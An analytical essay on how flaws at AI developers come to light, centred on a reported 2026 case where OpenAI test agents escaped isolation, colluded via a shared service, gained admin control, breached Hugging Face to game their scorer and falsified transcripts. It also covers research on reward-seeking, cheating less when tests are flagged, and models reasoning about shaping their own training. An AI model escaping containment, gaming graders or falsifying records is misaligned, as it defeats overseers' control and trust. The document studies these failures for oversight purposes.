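Fraud whistleblowers have faced similar consequences. Employees who exposed fraud stayed anonymous in 45% of cases. In 82% of the cases where they gave their names, they alleged that they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came out in some other way. But journalists who broke such stories were more likely than similar colleagues to get better jobs.

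### Protection and rewards

Companies can also silence former employees. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had earned. OpenAI dropped the practice within days and released former employees from most of these agreements. A month later 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal.

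California's SB 53 partly fills that gap. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. This protection applies even if the developer has broken no other law. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously and give them monthly updates on how the company is responding.

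SB 53 protects employees' reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists or independent safety groups. It may also not protect an employee outside the safety staff who happens to discover a problem. The law doesn't cover concerns about harms below its high threshold for catastrophic risk, unless the company has violated SB 53 itself. An employee with a document like Meta's chatbot rules would probably have to rely on other laws for protection.

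The EU's protection is broader in several ways. Gibson describes a directive that requires member states to provide confidential channels for reporting breaches of EU rules and to protect workers from retaliation. It covers contractors as well as employees, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. Workers are also protected if they go to the press after official channels have failed to act in time, or if they have reason to believe that the public faces an imminent danger. But the report must generally concern a breach of the law, and it is unclear how far the AI Act applies to a model before its release, so a worker who reports a dangerous experiment may not know in advance whether the law protects them.

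Legal protection alone may not persuade people to come forward. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after Enron, led employees to expose more frauds. Financial rewards seemed to make a difference. A separate American law gives people who report fraud against the government 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained when the researchers accounted for some of the other differences between health care and other industries.

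Neither SB 53 nor the EU directive offers a reward. Rewards would be harder to design for AI, because a near miss produces no recovered money to share. A regulator could instead pay a fixed sum for evidence that leads to a penalty or a safety order. These payments might also attract weak claims, so the regulator would need enough staff to sort them.

### Scorecards and open letters

Critics without inside information can still put pressure on a company. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so technical difficulty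 does not explain many of the gaps.

The scorecard found that most companies' policies included almost no commitment to look for kinds of risk not yet identified. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Phrases such as "may consider" left companies free to decide later whether to pause development, and some commitments had become weaker in new versions without explanation. Outsiders can notice such changes by comparing versions, without the company's cooperation.

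A policy is only evidence of what a company has promised. Stelling and colleagues note that their scores may not reflect what companies actually do, and that they checked for the presence of commitments without judging their quality. A company could score well and ignore its own rules, or have a vague policy and be careful in practice. Because nobody tested any models, the scores can't reveal flaws in them.

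Similarly, an open letter may influence developers without revealing new risks. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers called for tools that would make it possible to slow automated AI development. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, partly in response, while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. The letter may therefore have changed what the companies did, but it didn't reveal those incidents. Its effect was also limited. OpenAI told reporters in September that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

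These examples fit the view that public criticism can force companies to act or disclose something but seldom uncovers a new technical flaw. Critics who run tests themselves are a clear exception. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. With only black-box access, Buolamwini and Gebru gave the public its first precise measurement of this disparity.

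Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the tests for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding two companies that the first study had not named. The three original companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The two new ones, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The comparison suggests that companies respond when a critic names them and publishes a measured fault. It doesn't prove that criticism caused the improvement, because it covered only five companies and the ones named were not chosen at random.

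Outside testing can find flaws in AI systems, and publicity then adds pressure to repair them. Without a test or a leaked document, critics mostly draw attention to already disclosed flaws or to gaps in a company's promises.

### What outsiders overlook or cannot study

Journalists and the public pay most attention to harms whose victims they can picture. Reuters flagged several kinds of troubling passages to Meta, including ones about romance with children, race, false information and violence. Meta removed those about romance with children but told Reuters that it had not revised others. The danger to children may well have deserved the fastest response, but a company that fixes only what causes the most outrage will leave other flaws in place, especially those that do a little harm to many people or have not hurt anyone yet.

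The media expose a higher share of large frauds, which supports the same conclusion. Dyck and colleagues attribute this to journalists' incentives, because exposing a minor irregularity at an obscure company doesn't make a journalist famous. Coverage of AI is likely to favour famous developers for the same reason. A dangerous flaw in software that a small company supplies to hospitals could attract little notice until it harms a patient, and many public databases would then record it as a rare event.

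Companies can also discourage outside research without winning in court. About 1,500 volunteers installed a browser add-on that shared what they saw on Instagram with AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit studying how the platform ranks posts. In 2021 AlgorithmWatch ended the project after Facebook, which owned Instagram, told it that the work broke the platform's terms of service. The group said it feared a lawsuit that it couldn't afford. Facebook said it had concerns about privacy and had wanted the group to comply with its rules so that the research could continue.

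Researchers who test AI models for dangerous behaviour risk being banned or sued, because their requests can resemble those of someone trying to misuse the model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, argued that companies' terms of use and account bans deter such research. The paper proposed that companies promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Companies would still need to tell researchers from attackers, so the paper proposed that independent reviewers help, to prevent a company from simply excluding its critics.

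Deterrence also distorts the record of who finds what. An incident database contains the stories that someone was able to investigate and publish. If a researcher abandons a test after reading the terms of service, or an employee withholds a document, the flaw goes unrecorded for a reason unrelated to how dangerous it is.

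## How each channel performed in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Both companies later published detailed timelines, and outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Their reports show what each detection channel caught and how long it took.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it relied on the test environment to keep the agents off the internet.

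### Who knew what, and when

The times below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report. The intrusion's end time comes from Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date (UTC) | Event | Time since the break-in began |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents in newly started test runs reach the internet | 3.2 days before |
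| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain data from inside Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The agents' last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off their access | 2.4 days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, not knowing whose agents were responsible | About 5 days |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected | About 6 days |
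| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI receives an alert about other activity by its agents | 8.3 days |
| 20 July | The two companies realise that they are investigating the same incident | About 9 days |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its agents were responsible | About 10 days |

Hugging Face took at most 2.4 days to detect the intruder. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it noticed the break-in through software that uses language models to pick out real threats from many security signals. But the agents did most of their work over a weekend, and about 94% of their 17,600 recorded actions came before Monday 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several security tools had produced warnings, but that nobody connected them while the attack was running because the warnings were given too low a priority. Hugging Face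 has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

The damage was limited. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the test, though according to OpenAI's report they also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but not who was running the agent or which model it used. It reported the intrusion to the police. It also tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face finished the analysis with an open-weight model on its own computers.

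OpenAI had records of its agents' activity from the start but took much longer to discover the intrusion. The alert on 19 July came 11.5 days after the agents had reached the internet. It concerned their activity in OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

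OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion almost by accident. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its investigation. If the companies had compared evidence when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days earlier.

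Hugging Face detected the attack by monitoring its own systems, which from OpenAI's side counted as outside observation. Outside observation worked here because the agents attacked a company with a capable security team. On 19 July, agents took control of part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, which no outsider could have noticed.

### The warnings OpenAI already had

The flaw existed long before the break-in. On 12 May, during training, an agent missing a file it needed left a message for other agents on a shared internal service. Other agents found the message and began to leave their own. By 26 May, agents had used the same service to reach the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI saw some of this around that time.

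On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual network activity. They traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages, but the staff on call said the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service failed under the load, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. Staff took the service offline, repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

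OpenAI arguably detected the problem on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, because the staff on call had noticed the behaviour and could have recommended stopping the test. However, they didn't recognise how serious it was. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders still didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

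OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had previously concentrated on staff use of coding agents rather than on research tests. It says its current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If staff had then reacted as quickly as they did on 19 July, they would have prevented the break-in. But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and an alert on 27 June had not been enough. A new response rule may therefore matter as much as the new software. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

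### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI brought in two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. Their report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 of them took part in the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. Their written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their assigned task.

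The investigators also corrected Hugging Face's explanation of the agents' motive, finding that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had not obtained in the intended way. Hugging Face had inferred from its logs that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had found a way to produce the answers. Hugging Face could not have seen the motive in its own logs, because the evidence was in the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI had.

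Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. The cases found were small, obvious experiments that seemed aimed at fooling the scorer rather than people, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden changes. The agents could alter these records without any employee knowing.

The two reports are hard to reconcile on this point. OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors, but the investigators found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their assignment.

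Shortly before the investigation began, METR described what a thorough inquiry into such an incident would require, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues got considerably less than METR had described.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents |
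| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because training was outside the scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI said it had locked its own researchers out of the unreleased model too. The company limited the investigation to seven agreed questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's safeguards and response. The investigators therefore couldn't say why staff had allowed the test to continue on 27 June.

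OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, apart from removals disclosed in the report.

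There was too much material for three people to read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. Other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra said the investigators did not believe the model had deceived them but had no way to confirm this.

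Critics objected that this was not an independent investigation. OpenAI had chosen the questions, could edit the answers, and could refuse to invite the same people next time. Some wanted the law to require that serious AI incidents be investigated by people with the kind of access and editorial freedom that American air crash investigators have.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this criticism. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgement during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions, and they consider the exercise "an excellent precedent" because OpenAI let outsiders in early and shared more data on request.

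The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, because the researchers could trace messages back to the agents that wrote them. It also produced findings that were awkward for OpenAI, such as the falsified transcripts. It provides no evidence either way on whether OpenAI had been careless, because the company had excluded the questions that would have tested this.

### What the press added

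Journalists did not discover the intrusion. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported Hugging Face's account on 20 July, the day before OpenAI named itself. After that, reporters and bloggers mostly compared the companies' statements and pointed out what they left out.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in early August. Almost three weeks before OpenAI's full report, Willison reported that the trouble had begun in May and that a request to cancel credentials had revealed the connection.

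Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, emphasised that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week later, and judged its monitoring inadequate. She also noted that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions given to the agents, which Wijk and colleagues had described only in general terms. Agents were told to use one particular weakness in each program and that other approaches would fail. Forlini also relayed the correction to earlier news coverage, which had got the agents' motive wrong.

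Schneier on Security questioned why the US authorities were not charging OpenAI under computer crime law, and suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Officials have moved more slowly than the press. In December, the European Commission was still preparing a formal investigation.

### What an earlier inspection might have found

The companies' reports mention no outside inspection of the test environment before July, so we can only infer what an inspector would have found. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, had given reason for an inspection by documenting 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments.

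The most visible weakness was probably the network's design. OpenAI had put the agents in separate environments but let all of them reach a shared service connected to the internet. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) calls this a classic failure of isolation. An inspector with a network diagram could have asked what would happen if an agent took control of that service, without knowing how an agent might do it.

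From 12 May an inspector could also have found the agents' messages on the service, and from late May could have spoken to staff who had seen agents reach the internet. The reasoning that OpenAI's models wrote during training held further evidence. OpenAI later reviewed this reasoning and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for things they were not supposed to use.

The test itself was another warning. OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and the test's creators had suggested that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI later found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from this unsolved 22%. An inspector could have asked what a very persistent agent would do if it had no honest way to succeed.

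About 60 days passed between the first message and the break-in. If each inspection had a 60% chance of catching a danger that was present, as in the worked example, a yearly inspection would have had about a 10% chance of catching this one in time, and monthly inspections an 84% chance. These figures may be too high, since OpenAI's own staff saw much of the evidence and did not understand what it meant.

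An inspector would probably not have found the unknown software weaknesses that the agents exploited. Repairing one weakness might not have been enough either, as OpenAI learned when it restarted the tests on 7 July. Cotra told Axios that only securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. An inspector might therefore have done more good by asking the staff on call what would make them stop a test. Their decision on 27 June suggests that they would not stop one just because agents had got round restrictions.

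## Flaws that only inspection can find in time

Inspection is necessary for finding flaws that give no outside sign in time and whose evidence only an inspector can see. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's poorly isolated test environment met only the first of these conditions. Outsiders couldn't see it, but OpenAI's own staff had already noticed much of the evidence.

Five other classes of flaw raise the same question:

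- behaviour that only rare conditions set off
- goals or habits that a model acquires in training
- poor protection of model weights against theft
- gaps in a company's own monitoring
- bad safety decisions, such as skipping a test or overruling staff who object

### The crack in the Silver Bridge

The United States has national rules for bridge inspectors because of a collapse caused by a flaw that nobody could see. On 15 December 1967, the Silver Bridge between Point Pleasant, West Virginia, and Ohio collapsed during the evening rush hour, killing 46 people. The bridge hung from chains of long steel bars, joined by pins through holes at their ends. The federal National Transportation Safety Board traced the collapse to a crack about a tenth of an inch deep beside one of those holes. Corrosion and stress had enlarged the crack over the bridge's 40 years until the bar broke.

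Congress responded in 1968 by calling for national inspection standards. From 1971, federal rules required states to inspect bridges on federally funded highways at least every two years.

Inspectors following those rules would probably still have missed the crack. The board concluded that they could not have seen that part of the bar, and that no method known at the time would have revealed the crack unless they took the joint apart. But an engineer with the drawings could have noticed that each link of the chain had only two bars, so if one broke, the other could not hold the bridge up. After the collapse, officials closed a bridge of similar design upriver at St Marys and later demolished it.

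Someone inspecting an AI company can also look for places where a single failure would lead to disaster, without having to predict the failure. The shared service that connected OpenAI's test environments to the internet was one such place.

### Behaviour that rare conditions set off

A model may behave well until a user mentions a particular law or a program runs on a particular date. Users notice nothing before then, but there is already evidence of the flaw in the weights and sometimes in the training data, which usually only the developer can see.

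If the condition is fairly common, outsiders can find it by experiment. In November 2026, within days of Anthropic releasing Claude Fable 5.2, peralice gave the model a task that tempted it to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

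The researcher had first run Fable 5.2 on a wider set of tasks and found almost no cheating on most of them. The few answers that the grading software flagged looked at first like the software's mistakes, but closer inspection showed that the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences mattered. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it needed no special access.

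Outsiders can find common triggers without inspection, but they have much less chance of finding one that almost never occurs. If such a trigger first occurs in a crisis and the harm is irreversible, user reports will come too late, and someone who can read the training data may be the only person who can give a warning. The teams that found the planted objective in Anthropic's auditing game had both the weights and the data. But proofs about undetectable backdoors show that even this access is not enough for some simple models, so inspection may still miss the rarest triggers.

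### How a model learns to please its grader

Developers improve a model partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores the model's work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One model may learn to do what its developers want, while another learns to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, but they differ when it makes mistakes or when nobody is grading.

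*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured it by changing what models believed about their graders. If a model is trying to please its grader, its behaviour should change when it learns that the grader wants something else.

To teach the models each claim, the researchers trained them on about 4,600 invented documents, such as company memos, news articles and textbooks, that presented it as fact. They chose this over putting the claim in the prompt, where a model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. In one trial that used the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that the user preferred.

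A single claim would have left the result ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code and then adopts it, it may have inferred that users like that style too. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model and gave them opposite beliefs. For example, one copy learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, while the other learned the reverse. Let R₁ be how often the first copy uses single marks and R₂ how often the second does. The gap

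R₁ − R₂

is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with the leadership.

A habit that already appears 98% of the time can't become much more common, so for most comparisons the researchers converted each rate R into log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), before subtracting.

To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the version trained to please users slightly preferred the grader. The researchers think this version had not learned its role well, but the method may also be less reliable on some tasks.

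### What four stages of one training run revealed

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training. All four came from one run in the development of OpenAI's o3. This run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

The researchers tested three choices of coding style and all six pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Each combination had two opposite beliefs, so they retrained 36 models per checkpoint, or 144 in all. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader generally grew during training. Results for the pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to every authority it read about.

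A preference for one kind of quotation mark is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. It could then either keep its promise and fail the task or break its promise and finish. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

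| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 for the late one. The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read the documents, so the documents had not taught it to be dishonest. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

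The 9% figure shows why tests of behaviour can mislead. If a model infers that a test rewards honesty, it may act honestly for that reason alone, and a good score will be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the rise was smaller and less certain. The researchers also had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, so if they found nothing in a new model, they could not be sure it was free of reward-seeking. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not measure.

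The study also came too late to affect the release of o3, which OpenAI had made available 15 months earlier, in April 2025. Because the checkpoints had no safety training, the results don't show how the released model behaves, but they demonstrate what inspectors could find during training.

### Why inspectors would need the earlier versions

Discovering the trend required several checkpoints and the ability to retrain each one, so nobody with only the released o3 could have done it. OpenAI had the checkpoints and could retrain them, and Apollo's researchers worked with OpenAI by agreement.

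Reading the models' reasoning would not have been enough. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two of the checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at it in 39% to 42%. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that, by the end of this kind of training, some reasoning was so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in a test.

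OpenAI could have done the whole study itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers audit checkpoints for reward-seeking during training. But outsiders would then have to trust the developer to search thoroughly and publish what it found.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should be allowed to examine training runs too. A model that secretly pursues its own aims could pass every test of the finished version if it misbehaves only when nobody can catch it and if people cannot follow its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint might be worse at hiding its aims or easier to understand.

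Apollo proposes that reviewers could test the checkpoints, examine the data and scoring used in training, or study the decisions the developer made along the way. The decisions matter because developers repair problems during training. For example, a developer who sees alarming reasoning might add examples of more acceptable reasoning. Each repair may be sensible, but many rounds of repairs may teach the model to hide its reasoning, and a reviewer who sees only the last round could miss this.

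Such a review could run alongside training, so it need not delay a release. But Apollo Research is very uncertain whether hidden aims would be easier to find during training. It also acknowledges that nobody knows how to test for them properly, even with perfect access, because nobody has yet seen a model develop hidden aims on its own.

### What public weights let outsiders see

Outsiders can do some of an inspector's work on a model whose weights are public. Anyone with enough computing power can run one such model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and read its unedited reasoning. While reading transcripts from routine tests, two Apollo researchers noticed that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). For example, it considered that training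 might reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and it appeared in tests that never mentioned training.

A model with harmful aims could use the same reasoning to protect them, behaving well during training so that they stayed unchanged and then pursuing them after release. GLM-5.3 seemed to think that its developer wanted it to have the aims it was protecting, so the finding is a warning about what models can do and not evidence that GLM-5.3 was plotting against its developer.

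Other outsiders were studying the same model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested its hacking skills and safeguards for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its own assessment. Nobody had to negotiate with Zhipu over what they could examine.

But public weights don't include the earlier checkpoints, so Højmark and Newman could only guess that the habit grew out of reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. They want researchers to study it throughout training. They also discovered the habit after Zhipu had published the weights, so if it had been dangerous, Zhipu could not have recalled the copies.

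OpenAI describes similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. In some examples, the model generated requests to leave its own outputs out of training. A developer that sees this during training can still change the model before anyone outside has a copy, but outsiders depend on the developer to tell them about it.

For closed models, there is a strong case that only people with inside access can find such habits in time. It is much less certain how much harm the habits would do in a finished model.

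### Weak isolation and stolen weights

The remaining flaws are in the company, not the model. An inspector can check network diagrams, access rules and logs for weak isolation, and outsiders can see none of these. But agents may escape in small ways before they do anything serious, as OpenAI's did weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. A company that treats such incidents as warnings can fix the flaw without an inspector.

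The harm to Hugging Face was largely repairable, since the company could replace its stolen credentials. A later escape might do permanent harm if, for example, an agent copied its own weights to computers outside the company or destroyed records that a hospital had not backed up. Inspection is valuable because the first escape could be serious, but it isn't the only source of warning.

Poor protection of weights is different because a thief takes only a copy, so the theft may leave no outside sign. Before a theft, the evidence of poor protection includes who can copy the files, which transfers the company records, and whether security staff would notice a very large transfer. Inspectors can examine these arrangements or hire friendly hackers to try to get around them.

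In the best-known leak of model weights, Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. The post made the leak obvious, but Meta could not get the copies back. A spy would have kept the theft secret, so public cases are probably weak evidence of how often spies succeed.

Outsiders may not hear about lesser break-ins either. In July 2024 *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI kept its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023, but the public learned of the break-in more than a year later, from people who knew about it.

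Theft of model weights is the clearest case for inspection, since the company may get no warning from smaller incidents and cannot undo the loss. An employee can warn of poor security before a theft, but few employees can see all of a company's defences, and publishing details of the weaknesses would help thieves. An inspector can report them privately to someone with the power to demand repairs.

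### Gaps in monitoring and bad decisions

A gap in monitoring, like a broken fire extinguisher, can go unnoticed until it matters. If a company doesn't monitor some of its agents, the lack of alerts from those agents may look like good behaviour. The gap is especially dangerous if the company has turned off those agents' safeguards for testing.

An inspector can check a list of every place where the company runs a model against the places it monitors. The inspector can also arrange a harmless drill in which an agent attempts something forbidden, and time how quickly staff respond. Four companies told METR how they monitored their internal agents, but the public learned of the gap in OpenAI's monitoring only after the Hugging Face intrusion.

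A good company will run its own drills. If a company doesn't, the gap may go unnoticed until something has gone wrong. Staff can close the gap then, but they can't recreate logs the company never kept, so the case for inspection is strong here too.

The claim that only inspection can find flaws in time is weakest for safety decisions. If managers skipped a test or overruled their staff, the evidence is in messages, minutes and people's memories. Employees can reveal it, and they often have. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week before its launch that May, and that some of the safety team felt pressured to hurry. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. Press reports also revealed Meta's chatbot rules and OpenAI's decision not to alert police about the Tumbler Ridge account.

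These reports all came after the decisions had taken effect. An inspector who asked before each launch whether anyone had wanted a delay might have learned of some of these decisions sooner. But employees could also have spoken earlier, so inspection was not the only way to get the evidence.

| Class of flaw | Evidence before harm | Who can see it | How known cases came to light | Can the harm be undone? | Is inspection the only way to find it in time? |
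|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour set off by rare conditions | Weights, training data, sometimes test results | The developer; anyone, if the weights are public | Outside tests and auditing games | Often, unless the first occurrence is catastrophic | Weak claim: outsiders find common triggers, and inspectors may miss rare ones |
| Goals or habits from training | Checkpoints, training data, models' reasoning | The developer and those it admits; outsiders can study only the finished model if its weights are public | Joint research, developers' own reviews, outside study of public weights | Before release, by retraining; afterwards, not if the weights are public | Strong claim for closed models, but limited evidence of harm |
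| Weak isolation of tests | Network diagrams, logs, small escapes | The developer's staff and inspectors | Developers' alerts and the victim's monitoring | Largely, in the Hugging Face case; a worse escape could do permanent harm | Weak claim: small escapes often give warning |
| Poor protection of weights | Access rules, transfer logs, results of trial attacks | Security staff, inspectors and perhaps thieves | Public posting of LLaMA; insiders' accounts of a lesser break-in | No, once others have copies | Strong claim |
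| Gaps in monitoring | Lists of what the company monitors, missing logs, drills | The developer's staff and inspectors | METR's review; the inquiry after the Hugging Face intrusion | The gap can be closed, but not always the harm it hid | Strong claim, unless the company tests itself |
| Bad safety decisions | Messages, minutes, staff's memories | Managers, other employees and inspectors | Mainly insiders and journalists | Sometimes, if someone acts before the harm | No, because insiders can reveal them |

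### What inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

Inspectors may miss a flaw even when only inspection can find it in time. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio found a large cavity beside it. Water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick, which was not designed to hold back the reactor's water, still did so against about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

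Workers had inspected the lid during refuelling shutdowns in 1996, 1998 and 2000. Each time they left part of it covered in boric acid deposits that hid the metal underneath, so the second and third inspections added little to the first.

Other signs included boric acid fouling the building's air coolers and rust clogging the filters of its radiation monitors, which staff had to replace repeatedly. Staff treated these as separate maintenance problems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had its own inspectors at the plant, and a commission task force concluded later in 2002 that the commission had failed to put together information it already had. The task force also criticised the plant and the industry for failing to learn from leaks elsewhere.

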